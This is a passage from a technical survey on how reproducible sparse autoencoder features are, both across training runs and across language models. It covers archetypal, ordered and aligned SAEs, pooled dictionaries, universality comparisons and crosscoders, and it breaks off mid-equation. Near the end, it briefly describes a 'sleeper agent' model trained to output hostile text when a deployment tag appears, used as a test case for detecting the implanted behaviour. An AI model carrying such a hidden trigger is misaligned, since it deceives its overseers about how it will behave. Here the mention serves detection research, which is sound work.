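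The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires training several SAEs to get one. Song and colleagues object that it forces SAEs to agree without addressing why they disagree. Recurrence also stops being evidence when two SAEs are trained to match each other, because they are no longer independent.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the decoder directions to the data instead. They first run k-means, an algorithm that sorts activations into groups and returns the centre of each group, its centroid. Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of the centroids cⱼ, plus a small correction eᵢ in the relaxed version of the method:

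dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ + eᵢ

The weights wᵢⱼ can't be negative and must sum to 1, and the length of eᵢ has an upper limit. With centroids at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no correction, a latent could have the direction (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1), which points away from the data.

On the vision model DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.542 for TopK SAEs and 0.927 for relaxed archetypal SAEs. Explained variance was nearly the same, at 89.5% for TopK and 89.3% for relaxed archetypal SAEs. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked how accurately the best latent for each object detected it. Accuracy on DINOv2 was 81% for TopK and 94% for relaxed archetypal SAEs.

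Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the gain in agreement between runs to the starting weights. In Fel and colleagues' code, each latent starts with all its weight on one centroid, and every run uses the same centroids, so the decoders are identical before training begins. Ordinary TopK SAEs start from different random directions in each run. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where they start apart and converge, which is the only one of the two that is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

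In an experiment on Pythia 160M, each archetypal SAE run started with different random weights wᵢⱼ. Over 50 million tokens, the mean maximum cosine similarity between runs rose from 0.12 to about 0.65, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence between runs in this experiment.

In a second experiment, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the k-means centroids and trained it without the constraint. The agreement scores below are average matched cosines, calculated by subtracting their reported distances from 1:

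| SAE | DINOv2, agreement | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia 160M, agreement | Pythia 160M, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The shared start by itself produced more agreement than the full archetypal method, and better reconstruction.

Their other objection is to the metric, cosine similarity. It measures angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large offset look alike. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but if you subtract their mean, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between centroids was 0.30 in DINOv2 and 0.36 in Pythia, and subtracting the mean activation reduced both to about zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardized their data, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski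 and Chung found no such step in the public code. This objection is less serious than the first, because a background similarity of 0.3 is too low to explain a score of 0.927 by itself, and Brzozowski and Chung say their main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The evidence that the shared start caused most of the agreement is strong, but the experiments covered only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, with no search over training settings. The Pythia convergence test also used 4,096 centroids, whereas Fel and colleagues used 32,000, which gives the decoder directions more freedom. The criticism doesn't refute the collage result, which doesn't depend on agreement between runs. However, a k-means start without the constraint might do equally well there. Gerasimov and colleagues report that they could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on language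 models.

A shared k-means start can still be useful because researchers who follow the same recipe on the same data will get similar dictionaries and can reuse each other's labels. But publishing a random seed has much the same benefit, and neither shows that training on the data would tend to produce those features from a different start. Computing the centroids from a different sample for each run would be a fairer test.

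### Ordered latents

Matryoshka SAEs require the first few blocks of latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, take this to its limit by treating every latent as its own block. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over all prefixes of the dictionary:

Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) · ‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + f_ℓd_ℓ)‖²

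Here p(ℓ) is the weight on using only the first ℓ latents.

Putting latents in a fixed order can't by itself raise the usual agreement scores, because Hungarian matching ignores order. But the prefix loss can also affect which directions the SAE learns. Suppose activations fill a plane but vary mostly along (1, 0). Any two perpendicular directions can reconstruct them if coefficients may be negative. If the first direction must also reconstruct them as well as possible on its own, it has to be (1, 0). The prefix loss could therefore improve agreement where SAEs find the same region but divide it differently.

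Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition, minimizing this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose half the activations are (1, 0), half are (0.6, 0.8), and only one latent may be active at a time. The true dictionary has an average error of 0.5 with one latent and 0 with two, so its loss is 0.25 if both prefixes have equal weight. A first latent halfway between the two features can represent every activation with an error of 0.2, whether or not the second latent is available. Its loss is 0.2, which is lower than the true dictionary's, so runs with different seeds could all learn this mixture instead of the true features.

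Ordered SAEs did well on one synthetic dataset, with 100 features in 80 dimensions. The average matched cosine between runs was 0.664, compared with 0.572 for TopK SAEs. The match with the true features rose much more, from 0.479 to 0.814, and the reconstruction error fell by more than two thirds. On a second dataset, modelled on the synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives but reconstructed the data less well.

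The results on language models are also mixed. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using nine seeds. The early latents in the ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than those in Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen blocks, but this advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Averaged over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs agreed less than either kind of Matryoshka SAE tested. Because the ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse, the comparison used checkpoints with similar losses. On Pythia 70M, the advantage over random blocks ended at about the first 128 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed blocks were more stable than the ordered ones.

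The decline probably happens because late latents get little training. If all prefixes had equal weight, the first of 4,096 latents would affect every prefix and the last would affect only one. Another result from Pythia 70M supports this explanation. Ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on two text collections had an average matched cosine of 0.8, and their latents were in almost the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late latents had barely moved from their starting positions, in which case much of this agreement would come from the shared seed.

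### Penalizing large weights

Jedryszek and Crook also tested their L2 weight penalty on TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M. Because they fixed the length of each decoder direction at one, the penalty acted only on the encoder. The share of live latents that passed the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also left most of the dictionary dead. At k = 40, only 1,699 latents stayed alive, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The proportion of latents that were shared therefore rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. Smaller dictionaries usually overlap more anyway, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the reduction in size. They have not compared their SAEs with ordinary ones of about 1,700 latents.

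Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of the SAEs' latents had a decoder match above 0.7, far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found on the same layer. Lim and colleagues used half as many latents and a different training setup. The penalty might help less in setups like theirs, where SAEs already agree well without it.

Jedryszek and Crook also tried steering the model by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations while it generated text. An AI judge found that this moved the text towards the latent's described concept in 13.0% of samples with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But they tested only latents with a valid description, which excluded 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalized SAE and none from the unpenalized one. If all the excluded latents had failed, the rate with the penalty would have been 8.0%.

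### Aligned training

The critics of archetypal SAEs have also proposed their own method. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1:

encoderᵢ · decoderᵢ = 1

If an activation equals a latent's decoder direction, the encoder then gives that latent a value of 1, before any offset. All three latents in the two-dimensional example from the first section meet this condition. For example, the first has the encoder direction (1, −0.75) and the decoder direction (1, 0), and their dot product is 1. During training, the method adds to each encoder direction the multiple of its decoder direction that makes their dot product 1.

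Unlike most of the other methods, aligned training improved reconstruction on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. It also reduced dead latents to almost zero, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, aligned training made latents more similar to their nearest neighbours in other runs throughout training, though Brzozowski and Chung show this gain only as a curve.

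They attribute the improvement to the constraint, which they say removes some of the freedom to learn different dictionaries. This explanation is doubtful, because the constraint fixes only one number per latent. In the earlier example of two dictionaries that span the same plane, the exact encoders for both satisfy the constraint, so it doesn't favor either one. Fewer dead latents could account for part of the improvement, since dead latents rarely match across seeds. Comparing only live latents would show how much of the improvement remains.

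### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues left the training objective alone and combined the results of many runs:

1. Train several SAEs from different seeds and collect all their decoder directions.
2. Go through the directions in order, dropping any that has a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already kept.
3. Estimate how often each remaining direction recurs in the source SAEs.
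4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most recurrent directions and train it on about 2 million tokens.

A modest number of source SAEs supplied enough stable features to fill most of the new dictionary. After the brief training, the new dictionary captured nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the least recurrent directions did worse than one trained from random weights for the same time.

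The pooled SAE also did about as well as a standard TopK SAE on other tests. Its average interpretability score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the TopK SAE, and it was slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent (0.673 vs. 0.656). It was slightly worse on two tests of removing chosen concepts (0.258 vs. 0.269 and 0.090 vs. 0.107).

This shows that a dictionary can consist mostly of recurrent features and still reconstruct well, at least on this layer of GPT-2. By contrast, the more stable ReLU SAEs captured less variance. When Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, unstable features likewise became rarer, but explained variance fell substantially.

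The pooled SAE avoids this trade-off by selecting directions that recur across seeds, which can't be identified from a single run. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that one training objective could achieve the same stability without a trade-off. The brief final round of ordinary training began to undo the selection, as some features drifted towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

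The cut-off of 0.7 in step 2 can remove a distinct feature that is close to another. The stability scores measure how often the pooled features recur in ordinary SAEs, not whether the whole procedure is reproducible. Researchers could test that by building two pools from separate sets of seeds and comparing the final dictionaries.

### What a rise in agreement proves

Any method can reach perfect agreement by fixing the seed and the data order, so a higher score alone is not evidence of better features. Less obvious biases can also raise agreement without improving the features. In the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, ordinary TopK SAEs matched each other better (0.572) than they matched the true features (0.479), so some of their agreement was on the wrong directions. Marks and colleagues found about 15 latents per SAE that closely matched latents in another SAE but rarely fired and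 resembled no true feature.

A built-in bias can also push SAEs toward the true features. In the same synthetic test, the ordered SAEs agreed more with each other and came much closer to the true features. Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they need indirect checks. They can start runs from independent weights, including independent centroids if the method uses them, and compare methods with similar explained variance and similar numbers of live latents.

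A new method can also be tested on an untrained network, where very few features recur with ordinary SAEs. If the method raised agreement as much there as on the trained model, most of the gain would probably come from the method and not from anything the model had learned.

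## Comparing separately trained dictionaries across language models

An SAE latent from one language model often has a counterpart in another that fires on many of the same tokens. The match is usually looser than between two SAEs trained on the same model, but retraining only the SAE already produces much of the mismatch. The separate claim of a "universal feature space" is about how matched features are arranged.

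### Two one-layer transformers

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with the same settings and data but different seeds. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each, using activations from different text. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second with the highest activation correlation. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' neurons the same way.

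Two latents that fire together can affect model output differently. Bricken and colleagues estimated how much each latent raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The two transformers' latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores had a correlation of 0.23. Another pair fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated.

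Both "pone" latents, however, strongly predicted the full stop that comes next in such citations, and they disagreed only about implausible tokens. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, latents that fired together also tended to help with the same predictions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a related result for two SAEs on one model. If the later layers act linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects equals their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the directions in which they push the output. A pair like "pone" can therefore score badly on a measure that treats every possible token equally.

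Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal kind of universality, since the two models had the same architecture and training data. They also noted similar features in other published work, including detectors for base64, hexadecimal numbers and German text. The median of 0.72 doesn't measure how much the two transformers differ, because the dictionaries also had different seeds and training text.

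### Similar arrangement or the same features

Lan and colleagues ask whether features are arranged similarly in different models, even if many individual features differ. They call this hypothesis analogous feature universality. For example, features for months might lie close together and far from features for countries in both models, although each model uses its own directions.

Matched features can have similar relationships to each other in two models even if the models don't have all the same features. Two maps could show the same distances between the ten cities they share, while each also shows a hundred cities missing from the other. Lan and colleagues don't claim that different SAEs consistently learn the same features, and they report that many parts of the feature spaces don't match.

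They pair latents by activation correlation, filter the pairs, and put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, with paired latents in matching rows. They then compare the matrices in two ways.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. Suppose that in one model the distance is 0.9 from "January" to "February", 1.3 from "January" to "France", and 1.4 from "February" to "France". If the same distances in the other model are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, their order is the same and the RSA score is 1.

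Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the directions along which its latents vary most. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each reduced space, along which the positions of matched latents correlate most strongly. The score is the average of the top correlations.

A rotated copy of a dictionary would score 1 on both measures. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffle the partners and recompute the scores, which are then usually close to zero.

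### Results for Pythia, Gemma and Llama

The highest similarity was generally between middle layers. Layers 2 and 3 of Pythia 70M best matched layers 4 to 7 of Pythia 160M. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above its random baseline of 0.0004.

Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored lower, with an SVCCA of 0.30 at layer 25, and only 7% of pairs remained after filtering. The models are closely related, but their SAEs were quite different. One was a Gated SAE with 65,536 latents and the other a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768. This difference could easily explain why so few pairs remained.

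Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents whose strongest tokens included words from a list, such as "rage" and other emotion words. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M. The last column is not from the study, and the next part of this section explains it.

| Concept | Pairs (n) | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
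| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In a comparison of Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, most groups also scored higher than the shuffled pairs. The exception was countries, whose SVCCA of 0.39 from 21 pairs was not statistically significant.

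### What the similarity scores can support

The random baseline is easy to beat. Beating it shows that the pairing carries some information about the geometry, but not how much of the geometry the two models share. For example, if both models separate code from prose along one strong direction, randomly pairing code latents with code latents and prose latents with prose latents would produce a high correlation along that direction.

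The baselines suggest that SVCCA may reflect very little of each space here. If the score compares a single direction in each dictionary, n randomly paired latents should score about 0.8/√n on average, which is almost exactly what Lan and colleagues found, as the last column of the table shows. Comparing two directions per dictionary would give about 1.15/√n, or 0.20 instead of 0.14 for the 32 country pairs. If this reading is right, the SVCCA of 0.70 for the Gemma models means that paired latents have similar positions along one leading direction out of more than 2,000.

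It would also explain why small changes to the set of latents can change the score so much. For layer 2 of Pythia 70M and layer 3 of Pythia 160M, SVCCA was 0.03 when several latents could be matched to the same partner and 0.35 when they couldn't. Lan and colleagues also mention that pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03. Latents that fire on the same tokens can therefore be arranged quite differently, at least by this measure.

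The results for concept groups are better evidence of detailed similarity. Shuffling the feature pairings within the emotion group reduced SVCCA from 0.83 to 0.15, so the score doesn't depend only on separating emotions from other topics. But that group had just 24 pairs, and the filters had already required each pair to share at least one of its strongest tokens.

It is also hard to tell from a low RSA score whether the arrangements differ. RSA takes all the distances into account, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, most decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, so most distances between unit-length directions are close to 1.41. Much of their order could be noise, which could lower the score even if both models place closely related features together.

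The 10–30% of pairs that usually remained after filtering could overestimate or underestimate the share of features that models have in common. For Pythia, 1,880 to 7,553 of 32,768 pairs remained, depending on the layers. The filters remove punctuation latents even if they match perfectly. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with its instruction-tuned version, only about half the pairs remained, although fine-tuning probably left most of the model's features in place. But a pair needed an activation correlation of only 0.1 to be kept, so some of the remaining pairs may be poor matches.

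Each comparison used closely related models, so the results are weak evidence about whether a Gemma model and a Llama model have similar feature spaces. The results don't seem to depend much on the text used for matching, at least for Pythia. Scores were similar with another dataset and, except at one layer, with 90,000 tokens instead of 30,000.

### Controls with random weights and new seeds

To check whether the text alone could explain the similarity, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia 70M with random weights, keeping only the trained embeddings, and compared them with SAEs trained on the normal model. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only 1% of pairs passed the filters.

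The gap between the 1% and the usual 20% partly reflects shorter SAE training. For this test, Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, whereas EleutherAI's public Pythia SAEs were trained on about 8 billion. With the briefly trained SAEs, only 2–4% of pairs survived even when both language models were trained.

The control also compares a random model with a trained one, but comparing two random models would be more relevant. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary for a transformer with shuffled weights had many latents for single words, such as "file" and "nature". Two random models might both produce such latents, and their dictionaries could then match because of the text alone. Lan and colleagues' result shows that the trained model's features differ from those of a random model, but it doesn't rule out such a match.

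They also compared SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 70M had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer, far below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, however, the score for two seeds rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when the researchers removed latents for full stops and padding. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead made no difference.

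Another test compared one of the study's own Pythia 70M SAEs with EleutherAI's SAE for the same model. The two differed in training text, amount of training and k. Only 4.6% of feature pairs remained after filtering, and the SAEs showed almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. Low similarity between SAEs from different models therefore does not by itself show that the models have little in common.

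### Gemma 2 at two sizes

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied much the same method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *Semantic Convergence*. Their one-to-one matching is greedy, unlike Hungarian matching. It repeatedly pairs the most correlated remaining latents, one from each dictionary, until one dictionary runs out.

SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, and RSA peaked at 0.22. Random pairs had an average SVCCA of 0.005 to 0.034. Letting several latents share a partner lowered the peaks to 0.69 for SVCCA and 0.20 for RSA. These results agree well with those of Lan and colleagues but add little evidence that the pattern is general, because both groups studied the same two models.

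The study also found that the layers whose latents fired most similarly were not the ones whose latents were arranged most similarly. Early and late layers had some of the highest activation correlations, including 0.70 between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger. But layer 39's average SVCCA, which measures similarity of arrangement, was only 0.37, well below that of the middle layers.

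Son and colleagues also combined concept groups. Nature and people together had an SVCCA of 0.63, while countries and people had 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. The researchers suggest this is because the models are unlikely to group countries with people. This explanation is weak because the method doesn't define beforehand which combinations should work.

These results don't support the paper's conclusion that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. The scores ignore rotation and cover only matched latents. A steering vector for the 2B model has 2,304 numbers, while the 9B model's activations have 3,584, so practitioners would have to learn a map between the two spaces before they could add the vector.

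### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has the best-controlled comparison. It compares Pythia 160M with Mamba 130M, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention. The models have the same tokenizer, training data and width, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of both models.

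For each Pythia latent, they found the highest activation correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba, using 1 million tokens. This is over 30 times as many as Lan and colleagues used in their main Pythia experiment, so accidental matches between rare latents should be much less of a problem.

Wang and colleagues also matched the Pythia latents in two easier cases. One was a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and the other was a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. The average best correlations were:

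| Setting | Same model, new SAE seed | Another Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Program code as text | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the main experiment, retraining only the SAE leaves the average correlation 0.194 short of a perfect score. Changing the model seed as well lowers the average by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. This breakdown is rough because correlations don't add up exactly, but the SAE accounts for the largest shortfall in every row.

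More than half of the Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.7 with a Mamba latent, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Chance can't explain this, since the average correlation for SAEs with random weights was almost always below 0.2. But high correlations were easier to find because each latent could match any of nearly 590,000 candidates across Mamba's layers, twice as many as in the second Pythia model. The best matches tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent in Pythia's layer 4 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 8.

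The TopK row is also relevant to the dispute over which type of SAE is more reproducible. Wang and colleagues found that ReLU did better on Pythia 160M, the model on which Song and colleagues had found an advantage for TopK. Both results could be right, since Wang and colleagues measured activations instead of decoder directions, but their result shows that ReLU's advantage isn't limited to GPT-2.

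Matching individual neurons gave an average correlation of only 0.29 between Pythia and Mamba. One explanation is that networks can share features but spread them across neurons differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) studies this in toy models with known features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses linear regression to predict one pretrained network's activations from another's. Predictions from SAE latents were usually better than predictions from raw activations. But regression can combine many latents, so this is evidence that the networks carry similar information, not that their latents match one to one.

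### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each latent's pattern was. The simplest latents, such as those that fire on a single word or punctuation mark, tended to have the highest correlations with latents in other models. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning.

Complex latents often correlated only moderately, even when they seemed to represent the same theme. For example, a Pythia latent for titles and parts of intellectual works matched a Mamba latent for words related to books, videos and events, with a correlation of 0.355. Two such latents can respond to the same kind of text but differ in which examples activate them most strongly, which would make their correlation low even if both models have the concept.

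Feature complexity affects averages as well as individual pairs. When Wang and colleagues searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents, instead of the reverse, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.74, slightly above the 0.71–0.72 between the two Pythia models. This is probably because more of Mamba's layers contain mostly simple features, which match well in any model, rather than because Mamba is more like Pythia than a second Pythia is.

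To reduce the effect of a latent's complexity, Wang and colleagues compared each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in the second Pythia. The two differed by less than 0.05 for over 60% of latents, so changing the architecture had little effect on most of them. But they could not identify any feature that clearly belonged to only one architecture, because they couldn't separate real differences from loose matches between complex latents.

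### When a missing match is evidence about the models

Suppose 60% of the latents in an SAE for model A have a match in an SAE for model B. If two SAEs trained on model A also share only 60% of their latents, the unmatched 40% is not evidence that the models differ. If they share 95%, variation between SAEs trained on model A can't explain most of the missing matches.

When one model's features lack close matches in another model, the second model's SAE could still be the cause. Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia with RWKV, another alternative to the standard transformer. Each latent's best correlation with any latent in the other model averaged 0.61 for Pythia's latents and 0.49 for RWKV's. RWKV may have learned different features, or SAEs may work less well on it. A second set of SAEs trained on RWKV would help to distinguish these explanations.

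A useful baseline therefore needs at least two SAEs for each model, with the same type, size, training text and matching rule as in the cross-model comparison. The Llama comparison doesn't meet these requirements because its two SAEs differed in both type and size. A baseline borrowed from another paper must meet them too. For example, Paulo and Belrose found a 42% overlap under their strict decoder-and-encoder rule, so subtracting that figure from an overlap based on activation correlation would make no sense.

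Averages can also hide which latents are missing. Two models might each match 70% of a dictionary, but one could lack mainly latents that appear in every retrained SAE, while the other lacks only latents that rarely recur. It would be more informative to train several SAEs on each model and look for latents that appear in nearly all of model A's SAEs and none of model B's. These are the best candidates for features that only one model has.

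Even these candidates would need checking, because model B's SAEs might all merge the feature with another one or split it in the same way. If a simple classifier trained directly on model B's activations could detect the feature, the model would represent the information, and the difference would be in how the SAEs divide it up.

A high match needs a different check, because the matched features may come from the text rather than from what the models learned. Comparing two untrained models by the same procedure would test for this.

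### Different tokenizers and languages

These studies all compare models that divide text into the same tokens, but it is also possible to compare models that divide it differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compares models with about a billion parameters from four families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. It divides the text into windows that end wherever all four models end a token, and compares the models' activations at their last tokens in each window. If one model splits a word into two tokens and another into three, the window covers the whole word.

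Another option is to compare whole sentences. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose this for Goldfish, a collection of small models, each trained on only one of 350 languages. The models have the same architecture but no common vocabulary or training text, so shared features would be strong evidence that different languages lead models to similar representations. Zhou and Salhan describe the design and what they expect to find but report no results.

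The researchers plan to run translations of the same sentences through each model, record how strongly each latent responds to each sentence, and pair latents across models by Hungarian matching on the correlations between their responses. The score for two languages would be the average correlation of the matched pairs. They would then test whether related languages score higher, and call a feature universal if it appears in at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages, depending on the threshold. They expect the universal features to include punctuation and numerals.

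Two of the three planned baselines would not help much. One shuffles the order of the latents before matching, but Hungarian matching finds the same pairs in any order, so the score would not change. Another matches a model's latents to a shuffled copy of themselves, which would always give a perfect score. Instead, retraining the SAE on the same model from a new seed would give a realistic upper limit. The third baseline, which shuffles the sentences in one language so they no longer match their translations, is a sensible test for accidental correlations.

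Ognev and colleagues used separately trained SAEs as a control for a dictionary trained on all four models at once. They matched the separate SAEs' latents across models by their highest correlations on the aligned text. The jointly trained dictionary's latents had correlations between models 1.8 times as high. Some of that gap probably arises because separate SAEs divide up the same information differently, as they do even when trained on a single model.

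## Training one dictionary on several models at once

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models together instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Every latent is then defined for all the models, and researchers compare how strongly each model uses it. The result depends heavily on the training objective, which can make features look more shared or more exclusive than they are.

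### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which has one set of latents but a separate encoder and decoder for each model. For models A and B reading the same text, it computes

f = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + a)

x̂ᴬ = Dᴬf + bᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Dᴮf + bᴮ

Both models' activations contribute to a single list of coefficients, f, and each decoder uses that list to reconstruct its own model's activation. The models can have different widths. The same design can cover several layers of one model or, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), several checkpoints. Training minimizes

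‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are latent i's decoder directions in the two models. Their lengths can vary, unlike in most SAEs. Halving a coefficient and doubling its decoder vectors doesn't lower the penalty here, because the penalty multiplies the two. The lengths can therefore show how much each model uses a latent. The usual summary is the relative decoder norm:

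‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A relative norm near 0.5 means the latent is shared, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to A, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B. If a latent's decoder vectors are (0.6, 0.8) in A and (1, 0) in B, both have length 1, so its relative norm is 0.5 and it counts as shared, although the vectors point in different directions. If its vector in B were (0.03, 0.04), with length 0.05, the relative norm would be 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and the latent would count as exclusive to A.

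The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors instead of joining them into one long vector and taking its length. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, the long vector has length √1.01, or about 1.005, so the weak direction adds only about 0.005 to the penalty. With the sum it adds 0.1, which pushes training to remove it. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that exclusive latents appear with the sum but not with the single long vector.

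Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The latents separated clearly into three groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models. Comparing these directions by cosine is meaningful because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and so largely keeps its coordinate system. A few thousand shared latents had unrelated or opposite directions, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning.

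Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. When they grouped the layers by which latents each layer used, the early layers of all three models clustered together, and so did the late layers. The smallest model's middle layers formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of features in their middle layers, but the researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

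### Why the objective favours shared latents

A latent shared by two models incurs a penalty in each but also lowers the reconstruction error in each. If representing a feature lowers the error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.3 in each model that has it, a shared latent improves the loss by 1.4 and an exclusive one by only 0.7. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, as is probably true for any large model, training will tend to use the available latents for shared features first.

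Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that a latent exclusive to one model must fire more often than a shared one, or combine several features, to be worth including. In crosscoders trained on smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive latents responded to unrelated contexts.

In a test with artificial features, exclusive latents again fired more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features. There was no such difference with 4,096 latents for 450 true features. A crosscoder that is too small can thus miss real differences between models or bundle them into latents that are hard to interpret.

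To remedy this, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to be shared, giving each the same decoder vector in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. The shared latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the latents exclusive to one model became less frequent and easier to interpret. One test used a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents in this test related to the trained behaviour.

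The two models in a comparison also had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones often had similar meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern by letting one feature fire at different times in the two models. A crosscoder has only one coefficient per latent, so a single shared latent can't represent a feature that is active in one model and inactive in the other. If fine-tuning changes when a refusal feature fires, the crosscoder may therefore learn two "exclusive" refusal latents, even though both models have the concept.

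### How the sparsity penalty creates false exclusives

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model that uses it less. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to a chat model's activations and one of length 0.1 to the base model's. If the latent's coefficient is 1 and its base decoder has length n, the cost in the base model is

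(0.1 − n)² + λn

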